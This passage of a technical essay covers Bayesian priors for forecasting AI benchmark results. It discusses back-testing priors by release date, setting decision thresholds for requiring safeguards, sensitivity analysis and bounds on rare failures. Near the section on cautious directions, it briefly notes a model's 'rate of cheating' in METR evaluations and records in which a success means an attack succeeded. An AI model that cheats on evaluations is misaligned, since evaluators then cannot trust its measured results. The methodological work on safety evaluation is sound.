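The statistician's main explanation was the treatment of human times. In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than its length predicted was as hard as a task 4.7 times longer. The reanalysis used the same spread for tasks that people had completed and for tasks whose length someone had only estimated. A wrong estimate makes a task look unusually easy or hard for its length. The statistician's model treated the two groups separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured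 times.

The error in estimated task lengths reported in METR's March study implies a variance of about 1.1 on a natural log scale, whereas the spread in the reanalysis implies a variance of about 2.4. Errors could therefore account for almost half of the apparent variation among tasks with estimated lengths, but less among tasks with measured ones. These rough figures suggest that the spread in the reanalysis is too large, which makes its random-task horizons too short, but that much of the variation in difficulty is real.

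For most decisions, success on a random task is the relevant quantity, because a user can't tell beforehand whether a task is unusually hard for the system. Nguyen and Fithian define time horizons this way, and their item response model averages over the spread in difficulty. They also tested predictions near the 80% level on held-out families of tasks, and both of their models scored better than the logistic curve with a shared slope. More tests of this kind, restricted to tasks with measured times, would help settle the dispute. The reanalysis does not model errors in human times, because the public data contain only one time per task and the prior would probably determine most of the answer.

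## Testing the prior on systems it has not seen

An evaluator with results from six systems can test a prior by building it from the first five, as if the sixth hadn't been released, and checking how well it predicts the sixth system's results. This tests all the choices behind the prior together, including which records to keep, how much weight to give them, and whether to fit a trend.

### A test by release date

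The evaluator picks a cut-off date and fits the prior using only results from systems released before it. They predict the next system's result, score the prediction, move the cut-off past that system, and repeat. The cut-off applies to every choice based on data. If the evaluator sets the prior weight using results from all the systems, the later ones have already influenced the forecasts they are supposed to test.

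The score should come from a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability $q$ and the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$\text{E}\left[(q-Y)^2\right]=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

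The first term is noise that no forecast can remove, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. For a system that succeeds 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30. The absolute difference isn't a proper score because it rewards exaggeration, averaging 0.42 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for the forecast of 1.

For a count such as 30 of 50, the logarithmic score is more convenient. It is the logarithm of the probability that the prior gave to that exact count, calculated with the formula used to check for prior-data conflict. It is also proper, and higher scores are better.

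Suppose the evaluator had chosen a prior weight of 20 before seeing any results. The table compares three priors by the probability each assigned to the next system's results. One is flat, one is centred on the average of all earlier systems, and one is centred on a straight line in log-odds extended by one release.

| System predicted | Solved, of 50 | Flat prior | Average of earlier systems | Trend |
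|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 26 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 30 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.1% |

Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Over the three systems, the trend prior gave the results 28 times the probability that the flat prior did. The prior that ignored release order gave them only 1.5 times the flat prior's probability, and it did worse than the flat prior on system 6. The invented results lie so close to a straight line that they exaggerate the trend prior's lead, but the comparison works the same way on real records.

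The evaluator should also check coverage, which is the share of later results that fall inside the prior's 95% intervals. The prior that ignored order passes this check, since all three results fall inside its intervals. But each result falls in roughly the top 15% of its forecast distribution, so the prior is clearly too low. Recording where each result falls in the distribution, as well as whether it is inside the interval, helps reveal such errors.

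Three systems are far too few to measure coverage. If the intervals contained only 80% of results, an evaluator would need to test 14 systems before the chance of every result falling inside its interval dropped below 5%. An evaluator can get more tests by repeating the exercise on other benchmarks with long records, but these tests aren't independent, because one unusually strong release will make the forecasts too low on many benchmarks at once.

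To imitate the actual problem, the evaluator can also reveal the held-out system's results on 20 tasks, update the prior, and predict the results on the other 30. A prior that looks useful before any runs may make no difference once 20 results are known.

### Why random hold-outs flatter a prior

Many studies instead hide results at random and predict them from everything else. In the example, this lets the evaluator predict system 4 from systems 5 and 6 as well as the earlier ones. The average of the other five systems is 41%, five points below system 4's actual 46%. The average of the three released earlier is 31%, 15 points below. Over systems 4 to 6, the typical error is 13 points when the evaluator uses all the other systems and 18 points when they use only earlier ones.

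Random hold-outs also hide the direction of the error. In the test by date, every forecast is too low. But if we predict each of the six systems from the average of the other five, the forecasts are too high for the weak systems and too low for the strong ones, and the errors always add up to zero.

Real records show a similar gap. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used 1.62 million public results to train a system that ranks models. The correlation between its predicted rankings and the true ones was 0.87 when individual scores were hidden at random, but 0.40 for 375 models held out by release date. The two tests used different sets of models and datasets, so the drop only roughly indicates the size of the gap. Ndzomga's forecasts of agents' scores were also less accurate when they used only earlier submissions.

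A cut-off can fail if the forecaster already knows the answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing benchmark scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it did not. Some of the difference may come from legitimate knowledge of what a benchmark tests, but some may come from memory of published scores. The same problem can arise when experts choose a prior for a system whose results they have already read about.

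### A fitted mean that did no better than one half

The most straightforward test of a prior on an overall success rate comes from AIMS, a 2026 competition in predicting evaluation results. Ergun and colleagues fitted prior means to 17.7 million public responses and gave them a weight of 2. They used a separate mean for each model with enough records, and a global mean of about 0.51 for the rest. They tested the method on 79 system-benchmark pairs, using half of each pair's questions for learning and half for testing, across eight random splits.

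Each prior's overall score is a weighted average of its Brier scores after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed answers. The fitted means scored 0.2003, and the flat prior, a constant prior mean of 0.5 with the same weight, scored 0.1996. Before any answers were revealed, the fitted means scored 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always predicting one half. After 31 answers, the two priors' scores were the same to four decimal places.

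The same method scored 0.188 in the competition itself, 25% better than always predicting 0.5. This doesn't show that the fitted means helped, because the method also updated on the revealed answers, which a constant prediction can't do. In the test on 79 pairs, the flat prior with updating also beat the constant prediction, by 20%.

The prior weight mattered more than the mean. With the fitted means, a weight of 2 scored 0.200, a weight of 8 scored 0.209, and a weight of 32 scored 0.229. Weights below 2 were also slightly worse. A weight of 2 probably did best because the pairs differed so much. After 31 answers the Brier score was 0.174, nearly all of it noise of the form $p(1-p)$. For the average noise to be that low, the true success rates must typically have been about 28 percentage points away from one half. The formula that gave the six example systems a weight of 18 gives a weight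 of about 2 for a spread of 28 points. This doesn't mean that evaluators should always use 2, since the example systems differed by only about 11 points, which justifies a heavier prior.

This was also a weak test of the fitted means. For 46 of the 79 pairs, the model had no usable record, so the method used a global mean, which is almost 0.5. Ergun and colleagues had used the 79 pairs repeatedly while developing the method, so the best weight may partly reflect tuning. They held out related benchmarks together, but didn't split systems by release date or check whether the intervals had the right coverage.

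### BenchPress and a few scores from the new model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos split their data by date. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covers less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, predicts each missing score from the model's overall level, the benchmark's overall difficulty, and a correction based on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. When they hid half of each model's scores at random, the median error was 4.6 points.

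The test by date covered 27 models released from early 2025 to the release of GPT-5.1. Each model's scores were predicted using only data from models released before it, plus a few of its own scores.

| Scores revealed from the new model | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points |

Some of this improvement is an artefact, because revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 scores. If ten of them are revealed, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 errors on predicted scores. The median error on predicted scores must therefore be larger than 2.6 points, and the first row is the most trustworthy.

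Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that a small seed evaluation of the new model contributes more than extra historical models do. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the two side by side. They also found that, given three scores from each of the newest models, the method predicted better when it had learned from models in the middle third of the release timeline than from those in the oldest third. The choice of historical models can therefore matter as well as their number.

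The errors also differed between models by a factor of about 40 in the random test. Models with higher scores were easier to predict, as were those with a close match in the table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate the risk of each prediction, the 20% of predictions it rated safest had a median error of 1.8 points. An evaluator could use a similar estimate to widen the prior for an unusual system.

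### Priors on individual questions

The other two large tests used earlier models' results on each question, as described in the section on fitting a prior. Huang and colleagues estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks after running it on 1% of the questions. The figures below are averages over the nine benchmarks.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain average of randomly chosen questions | 6.7 points |
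| Earlier results on the same questions, random choice | 2.7 points |
| Earlier results on the same questions, active choice, no other data on the model | 1.9 points |
| Similarity of question text only, new model and new benchmark | 7.1 points |

Most of the gain came from the earlier results, since they helped a lot even when the questions were chosen at random. The version in the second row also used the model's scores on other benchmarks to decide which models to learn from. Without any earlier results on the same questions, the method beat plain sampling on six of the nine benchmarks but did slightly worse on average.

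These figures concern one model, and some of the "earlier" results came from later models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The method was therefore interpolating between known models, which is easier than predicting the next one. The choice of source model could also matter a lot. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from a single model, the error was below one point for the closely matched pair of Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but above ten points when the source was the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

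Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the case where the new model is stronger than all the old ones. They set aside the ten best models on each benchmark as targets, discarded the next 20% to create a gap, and built priors from a sample of the rest. This split by performance resembles a split by date when systems keep improving. Their error measure covers every possible number of questions and gives more weight to larger numbers.

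BayesAME scored 69 (lower is better) for these stronger models on the GPQA science questions, compared with 82 for the plain average of a random sample. Across six benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores, its error was lower than the plain average's by 10% to 31% for stronger models and by 20% to 37% for models picked at random. Earlier results therefore still helped when the new model was outside the old range, but less than they did for models picked at random.

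ProEval, Huang and colleagues' method, scored 418 on the same GPQA test. Across the six benchmarks, its error for stronger models was 5 to 16 times that of the plain average. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cordero Encinar and colleagues switched off ProEval's requirement of at least three similar models. Their measure also penalizes errors that remain after many questions, while Huang and colleagues measured the error after very few. But both methods started from the same kind of question-by-question record, so having that record isn't enough to ensure a low error.

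### Overall level and relative difficulty

Past results show how well systems have done overall and which tasks are harder than others. The overall scores go out of date with every release, but the ranking of tasks by difficulty may last longer, because a task that was harder than other tasks for system 5 will often be harder for system 7 too.

BayesAME can use the second without relying on the first. When many questions share the same pattern of past results, it estimates the full score as

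$$\hat R=\bar s_C-\bar\mu_C+\bar\mu,$$

where $\bar s_C$ is the new system's average on the tasks it attempted, $\bar\mu_C$ is its average forecast on those tasks, and $\bar\mu$ is its average forecast on all tasks. If every forecast is ten points too low, the last two terms both fall by ten points and the estimate doesn't change.

In the earlier example of unequal difficulty, the old systems solved 55% of the 20 tasks that the new system attempted and 42% of the whole suite. Using those averages as the forecasts gives an estimate of 70 − 55 + 42, or 57%, close to the 58% from the Rasch model. The estimate would be the same if every old system had scored ten points lower on every task.

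Four of the six pass-or-fail benchmarks in the test on stronger models used this formula. ProEval instead averages its forecasts over the whole benchmark, so an error in their overall level carries over into its estimate unless the new results correct it. They can't correct it for tasks that all the old models failed. This probably explains much of the difference between the two methods.

A prior on the overall rate is equivalent to a fixed number of extra runs, however many new ones there are, while knowledge of task difficulty reduces the noise in each new run, so its benefit grows with the number of runs. For a system with the mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks described earlier for system 6, the variance of a single result is 0.24 if the evaluator knows nothing about the tasks and 0.10 if they know every task's success probability. Each run with that knowledge is therefore equivalent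 to at most 2.4 runs without it.

| New runs | With a rate prior of weight 18 | With difficulty fully known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 12 |
| 20 | 38 | 48 |
| 200 | 218 | 480 |

The published gains are within or close to this limit. Error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so BayesAME's 10% to 37% reductions in error are very roughly like having 1.2 to 2.5 times as many questions.

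Task difficulty therefore carries more information than an overall rate in some settings, but perhaps not in all. In the AIMS test, the overall rate was worth only about two runs because systems and benchmarks varied so much. On a matched suite of tasks it can be worth much more, and with only five runs it may be worth more than anything known about difficulty, provided the rate is accurate. The nine-benchmark comparison by Huang and colleagues doesn't show how much each kind of information contributed, because it didn't include a prior based only on the earlier models' average score. With 1% of the questions, such a prior might also have done well.

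BenchPress fits the same explanation. Older models' scores indicate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, and the new model's first few scores indicate its overall level. METR found that one slope shared by all systems predicts better than separate slopes. There too, the pattern across tasks carried over, but the level had to be measured again.

Hariri and colleagues combined both kinds of information in their simulation, where old versions of invented models supplied the prior for the updated versions. They added each old trial to the counts for its own question. With 16 old trials and four new ones, the prior supplies 18 of the 22 observations behind each question's estimate, which explains why using many old trials eventually made the results worse. However, they measured only whether the models were ranked correctly. If every update had improved by the same ten points, the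 old trials could have preserved the ranking while making every score too low. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether such a prior is safe for a decision with a threshold.

Task difficulty matters even more when a system gets several attempts. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a task with success probability $p$. Suppose two systems each have an overall success rate of 50%. If the first has a 50% chance on every task, five attempts solve 97% of tasks. If the second always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, five attempts still solve only 50%. A prior on the overall rate is the same in both cases, whereas the hierarchical priors of Verine and colleagues also include the spread of success rates across tasks. The next system may have a different spread, so this part of the prior also needs to be tested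 on systems released later.

None of these studies combines a release-date cut-off with a proper score, a coverage check and a comparison with a flat prior. An evaluator who has results for each task can do all of this with old records and no new runs. Four versions are worth testing: a flat prior, a prior on the overall rate with a trend, a correction for task difficulty alone, and the trend and correction together. If the correction alone does as well as the combination, the evaluator can estimate the new system's overall level from the new runs instead of forecasting it.

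## Checking how far the conclusion depends on the prior

The evaluator in the example has to decide whether to require stricter safeguards, so they need to know whether another reasonable prior would change that decision. This depends partly on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $P$ be the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 60%, $F$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and $M$ the cost of missing a system above the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-P)F$ and not acting has an expected cost of $PM$, so acting is cheaper when

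$$P>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should act when $P$ is above 50%. If a miss is four times as bad, they should act when $P$ is above 20%. The table shows the result of applying both rules to the 14 successes in 20 runs, using the priors from earlier sections.

| Prior | Probability it gave to exactly 14 successes | Probability that the rate exceeds 60% | Act above 50%? | Act above 20%? |
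|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.048 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Complete pooling | 0.009 | Near 0 | No | No |
| Hierarchical, order ignored | 0.029 | 35% | No | Yes |
| Power prior, power of 0.1 | 0.022 | 16% | No | No |
| Robust mixture, order ignored | 0.033 | 48% | No | Yes |
| Trend | 0.129 | 87% | Yes | Yes |

The four priors that give a probability below 50% don't use the order of release. They differ mainly in how much weight they give the old average of 42%, and more weight lowers the probability.

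The old results count against all four. Complete pooling can't explain how much the six systems differed, and the test by release date showed that a prior centred on the old average was always too low. The new runs also favour the trend prior, which gave 14 successes about 4.5 times the probability that the hierarchical prior did. That is modest evidence from a single count, so the case for the trend prior rests mostly on the old results.

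### How quickly new runs outweigh the prior

Suppose two Beta priors have the same weight $k$ but different means, $m_1$ and $m_2$. After $s$ successes in $n$ runs, their posterior means differ by

$$\frac{km_1+s}{k+n}-\frac{km_2+s}{k+n}=d\cdot\frac{k}{k+n},\qquad d=m_1-m_2.$$

The trend and hierarchical priors both have a weight of about 18, so the successes cancel when one posterior mean is subtracted from the other. The evaluator can therefore calculate the difference before the runs. The prior means are 0.245 apart, so after 20 runs the difference is 0.245 × 18/38, or about 0.12.

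To shrink the gap to $\varepsilon$, the evaluator needs

$$n=k\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

runs in total. This gives 71 runs for a gap of five percentage points and 203 for a gap of two. At $300 a run, the first target would cost another $15,300.

Ergun and colleagues use the same formula to show that the prior mean matters little when its weight is only 2. Moving the mean from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the prediction after 31 answers by less than five percentage points. When they replayed their data with means across that range, the Brier scores after 31 answers stayed between 0.1742 and 0.1751. The overall scores, which include predictions made after few or no answers, ranged from 0.200 to 0.242. They also warn that a prediction that barely depends on the prior can still be wrong if the new sample is unrepresentative.

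Agreement on the decision can take fewer or more runs than agreement on the mean. If the observed rate stays at $r$, a prior with a mean of $m$ below the threshold $c$ allows the posterior mean to reach $c$ after

$$n=\frac{k(c-m)}{r-c}$$

runs. At an observed rate of 70%, that takes 32 runs under the hierarchical prior, 56 under the power prior and 542 under complete pooling. The evaluator would therefore need only about 12 more runs to bring the hierarchical prior into line with the trend prior, as long as the system kept succeeding at the same rate. If its rate were 62%, the hierarchical prior would need about 159 runs.

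### Trying a range of priors

An evaluator can check a prior before the runs with a prior predictive check, which simulates results from the prior. They draw a success rate from the prior, simulate 20 runs at that rate, count the successes, and repeat this thousands of times. The hierarchical prior puts 95% of its probability on 3 to 14 successes, while the trend prior puts 96% on 7 to 18. People who know the systems may have no opinion on Beta(7.5, 10.3), but they can probably say whether three successes in 20 runs would surprise them when the last system solved 60% of the tasks.

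The next step is to vary the prior's mean and weight over every value the evaluator could defend. In the grid below, a mean of 0.42 is the old average, 0.53 comes from giving older releases less weight, 0.60 from assuming no progress after system 6, and 0.67 from continuing the trend. Each entry is the probability, after the 20 runs, that the true rate exceeds 60%.

| Prior mean | Weight of 6 | Weight of 18 | Weight of 50 |
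|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 66% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.53 | 75% | 61% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 76% | 69% |
| 0.67 | 85% | 87% | 91% |

With a weight of 6, the probability is above 50% for every mean. The 0.60 row shows that the evaluator would still act at all three weights even if progress stopped at system 6.

It is often easier to find the prior at which the decision flips and ask whether anyone would defend it. With a weight of 18 and a 50% rule, the decision flips at a prior mean of about 0.49. Systems 5 and 6 solved 52% and 60% of the tasks, so anyone who argues against acting would have to expect the new system to do worse than both. If the mean is fixed at 0.42, the decision flips at a weight of about 11. This is less helpful, because the six systems' results are consistent with weights from about 1 to 106.

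A small change in the weight on the robust mixture's informative component would also reverse the decision. With a weight of 80%, the decision is not to act, but with a weight of about 77%, it would be to act. Nobody can judge that weight to within three percentage points, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the mixture's 48% as a reason not to act.

### Strengthening and weakening each part of the model

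A full grid becomes too large when a model has many parameters. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes raising the whole prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1, checking how the posterior changes, and then doing the same with the likelihood. The power prior described earlier uses similar algebra to discount old data, but here the powers are used only to test sensitivity.

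For a Beta prior, the power multiplies both exponents in the density:

$$\text{Beta}(a,b)^{\alpha}\;\propto\;\text{Beta}\bigl(\alpha(a-1)+1,\;\alpha(b-1)+1\bigr)$$

A large change makes the effect easier to see. Doubling the strength of the hierarchical prior ($\alpha=2$) turns Beta(7.5, 10.3) into Beta(14, 19.6) and lowers the posterior mean from 0.57 to 0.52. Doubling the likelihood, as if the system had succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, raises the mean to 0.61. The prior and the data conflict when strengthening the prior moves the posterior in one direction and strengthening the likelihood moves it in the other. Under the trend prior, doubling or halving either the prior or the likelihood leaves the mean between 0.67 and 0.70.

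If the prior affects the posterior but the likelihood hardly does, the data are too weak for the evaluator to learn much from them. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of an event believed to happen about once in 1,000 cases that never happens in a sample of 100.

The test takes little compute because it doesn't require refitting the model. Software that fits Bayesian models produces thousands of draws from the posterior. The test gives each draw $\theta$ a new weight of $p(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$, where $p$ is the prior density (or the likelihood, when testing that), and measures how far the reweighted distribution has moved. The warning threshold corresponds roughly to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations when $\alpha$ doubles. In the example, doubling the hierarchical prior shifts the mean by about 0.6.

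One of their case studies shows how a prior can be informative by accident. They predicted body fat from 13 measurements, using the same prior for every coefficient. The results looked reasonable, but the test flagged the coefficient for wrist size. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a coefficient of the same size gives wrist size less influence on the prediction, and the prior had pulled the wrist estimate towards zero. When they scaled the priors to each measurement, the estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

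The test can't flag a flat prior, because raising a flat prior to a power leaves it flat. It also can't move a prior's centre without changing its shape, so it won't show what would happen if the evaluator added a trend. In a hierarchical model, strengthening the likelihood mimics having more tasks per system, not more systems, but the example has too few systems. The evaluator should also scale only the top-level priors in such a model, since scaling the levels below would count the change twice.

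Kallioinen and colleagues warn against changing priors repeatedly until the warnings disappear. As with prior-data conflict, that would use the new runs twice.

### Carrying a set of priors

An evaluator who can't justify a single prior can take a set of priors, update each one separately on the evidence, and report the range of answers. This is a form of imprecise probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this updating rule.

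Suppose the set contains every Beta prior with a weight of 18 and a mean between 0.42 and 0.67. The sensitivity formula then gives a range of posterior means about 0.12 wide. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) points out that this width is the same whatever the new results are. Twenty successes in 20 runs would be far outside what the set predicts, but the range would be no wider than after 11 successes.

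To fix this, they also let the weight vary. If it can be anywhere from 6 to 18, the range of posterior means is 0.12 wide after 11 successes, 0.13 after 14, and 0.20 after 20. The extra width comes from priors that have the same mean but different weights, so surprising results move their means by different amounts. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) also recommends a range of weights, partly because a fixed weight of 2 makes estimates change too quickly in response to data in which an event has never occurred.

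With prior means from 0.42 to 0.67 and weights from 6 to 18, the probability that the new system's rate exceeds 60% ranges from 35% to 87%. The lower bound comes from a prior that ignored release order, which the range alone doesn't show, so the evaluator should report which prior produced each bound.

### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. It divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Results in one coding subdomain affect the estimates for other coding subdomains, but not those for reasoning.

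The success rate in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$ has the prior

$$\theta_{ij}\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(\mu_i\nu_i,\,(1-\mu_i)\nu_i\bigr),\qquad \mu_i\sim\text{Beta}(a_i,b_i),\qquad \nu_i\sim\text{Gamma}(c_i,d_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average success rate in the domain, and $\nu_i$ is the prior weight, which controls how strongly the subdomains resemble each other. The assessor gives a range for each of $a_i$, $b_i$, $c_i$ and $d_i$. The software fits the model for many combinations of values from those ranges and reports the highest and lowest results. It then combines the subdomains according to how often users are expected to need each one.

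Separate ranges for $a$ and $b$ can include beliefs that the assessor doesn't hold. The paper describes someone who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 and represents this by letting $a$ vary from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. But $a=8$ and $b=4$ give a mean of 0.67, which is below the stated range. Assessors can avoid this by setting ranges for the mean and weight instead.

The experiments covered four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two coding and two reading benchmarks. The expected mix of tasks mattered a lot for GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Its combined accuracy is 87% if nine-tenths of the tasks resemble the first benchmark and 59% if nine-tenths resemble the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change in mix moves accuracy by only about five points. An evaluator who varies the prior but fixes the mix of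 tasks could therefore miss a larger source of uncertainty than the prior.

To compare methods, the researchers simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. The table gives the results for the smaller samples when each method was given the correct mix of tasks.

| Method | Posterior median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Beta-binomial models, flat priors | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% |
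| Separate Beta-binomial models, informative priors | 58.0% | 55.4% to 60.4% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

The informative priors had an unfair advantage because they were centred on the true rates. Even so, the medians from the other three methods are within half a point of each other, and all fall inside HIP-LLM's range. That range doesn't include the true rate because it shows only how much the median depends on the prior. The 90% interval accounts for both this dependence and sampling error.

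These "small" samples contained 1,900 results, 95 times the evaluator's 20 runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about cases where the prior matters most. The researchers also tested samples ten times larger, but in two of the three comparisons HIP-LLM's published median lies outside its own 90% interval. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, so those figures need correcting before anyone relies on them.

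HIP-LLM also assumes that task outcomes are independent once the success rates are known. To make this more plausible, the researchers started a new session for every task and excluded agentic work in which memory or tools carry effects from one task to the next. To see what happens when the assumption fails, they kept one session open for about 300 questions, then raised the assumed success rate on that benchmark from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%, and the results shifted smoothly. This tests only a change in the rate, but dependence also reduces the information in a sample, as the earlier calculation for repeated attempts showed.

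### When the bounds don't settle the decision

One objection to imprecise probability is that the range may be too wide to use. Bounds of 35% and 87% fall on either side of 50%, so the evaluator can't use them to decide whether to act. If the set of priors is too inclusive, more runs may never settle the question. When the set has no limit on the weight of its priors, it will contain, after any number of runs, a prior heavy enough to have barely moved, so the bounds never narrow. Vallinder examines this kind of problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, for the view that a set should include every prior compatible with the evidence.

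A single prior would only have hidden the evaluator's uncertainty, but they still have to decide. They can cap the prior's weight, so that the bounds narrow as runs accumulate, and use the formulas above to work out how many more runs they need. They can also remove priors that failed tests on the old records. In the example, removing those centred on the old average leaves probabilities well above 50%, except for heavy priors with a mean of 0.53.

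If more runs aren't possible, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding what to do when different priors lead to different conclusions. Hill (2018) defends an account of rational decisions in which people's confidence in their beliefs matters as well as the beliefs themselves. An evaluator could rely on one well-supported prior for a decision that is easy to reverse, but require agreement across a wider set of priors before releasing a system that could cause serious harm. They should choose the set before seeing the results, because otherwise they could add an extreme prior to get the answer they want.

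### Which direction is cautious

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the lower end of HIP-LLM's range of medians for conservative decisions. That makes sense when success means doing a job reliably, but the lower end is the least cautious estimate when success means completing a dangerous task. Evaluators need to check what success means in every benchmark they combine because, as Ergun and colleagues note, a "positive" result in some records means that an attack succeeded.

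Pulling an estimate towards past results can be safe or unsafe, depending on those results. If earlier systems were weaker, the estimate of a dangerous capability will be too low, as it probably is with the hierarchical prior in the example.

When estimating a failure rate, the danger is that a prior based on safer earlier systems will make the new system look safer than it is. Suppose the earlier systems failed in 2% of uses, the prior has a weight of 100, and the new system fails in 4 of 50 runs, or 8%. The posterior mean is (2 + 4)/150, or 4%. If the limit is 5%, the new system's estimate falls below it only because of the prior. If the earlier systems had failed in 20% of uses, the estimate would have been 16%, which would probably have erred on the side of caution.

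Capability and safety don't always change together, so a prior based on older systems can be cautious for one but not the other. For instance, a prior based on the other public models METR had tested would have been too low for GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of cheating, whatever it implied about the model's ability.

Using the most accurate prior available and putting the caution into the decision rule is clearer than making the prior deliberately pessimistic. For example, an evaluator who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm can show this openly by lowering the probability needed for action from 50% to 20%. A pessimistic prior has a similar effect, but readers can't tell how much of the result comes from evidence and how much from caution.

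### What to disclose

Kallioinen and colleagues note that studies using Bayesian methods seldom report a sensitivity analysis. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarizes the US drug regulator's draft guidance, which covers borrowing from earlier trials, the criteria for success, and how often a design gives the wrong answer. In *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the law firm Hogan Lovells says the draft requires companies to justify how they use prior data and show that it won't bias the results.

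Any informative prior will bias the estimate when the new system is unusual, but an AI evaluator can report how often the whole procedure would lead to a mistake. Readers can't tell this from the 87% alone. A 50% rule would require safeguards after 11 successes in 20 under the trend prior, compared with 13 under the flat prior. With the trend prior, the rule would catch 99% of systems with a true success rate of 75%, but it would also raise a false alarm for 41% of systems with a true rate of 50%.

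A report should include:

- the decision, the threshold, and the probability required for action, with the costs that justify it;
- the old records used and rejected, and how they led to the prior;
- the prior's formula, mean and weight, and the date the evaluator fixed it;
- the new results for each task, so that readers can apply their own prior;
- the answer under a flat prior and under the strongest alternatives, including any that reverse the decision;
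- the prior mean or weight at which the decision flips;
- the chance of a false alarm and of a miss at several possible true rates;
- any change to the prior, likelihood or scoring rule after the runs began.

For the example, a report could state the main result in four sentences: "The system solved 14 of 20 tasks. We estimate an 87% probability that its true success rate exceeds 60%, using a prior based on the trend across six earlier systems and given the weight of 18 runs. A flat prior gives 80%, and a prior that ignores the trend gives 35%. We would not have required safeguards if a prior of the same weight had put the expected success rate below about 49% before the runs."

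## Estimating rare and severe failures

In the example, more runs would eventually have brought the estimates from the different priors into agreement. This takes far longer when estimating the rate of a rare and severe failure, such as deleting a customer's database, because the evaluator will probably see none in testing.

Suppose the new system completes 300 test runs without one. If its failure probability is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence:

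$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs, and lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

The data do little to distinguish between failure rates below the bound. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 99.7% chance. A clean result is therefore only 1.35 times as likely at the lower rate, although the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

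The Beta-binomial update has the same problem. With a Beta($a$, $b$) prior on the failure probability, $n$ clean runs add nothing to $a$, and the posterior mean is $a/(a+b+n)$. The estimate is almost proportional to $a$, which comes entirely from the prior. After 300 clean runs, Beta(1, 1) gives 0.33%, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.17% and Beta(0.1, 0.9) gives 0.03%. Each prior counts for at most two runs, yet the highest estimate is ten times the lowest. The same three priors would give success rates between 0.67 and 0.69 for the 14 successes in 20 runs.

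### Two-stage models from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers face this problem with protection systems that almost never fail. One response is to estimate typical failure rates from the records of many plants or systems. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-stage Bayesian models that some in the industry advocate for this. These are hierarchical models like the earlier ones for success rates, but fitted to failure counts. The two stages are the individual systems' failure rates and the distribution from which those rates are drawn.

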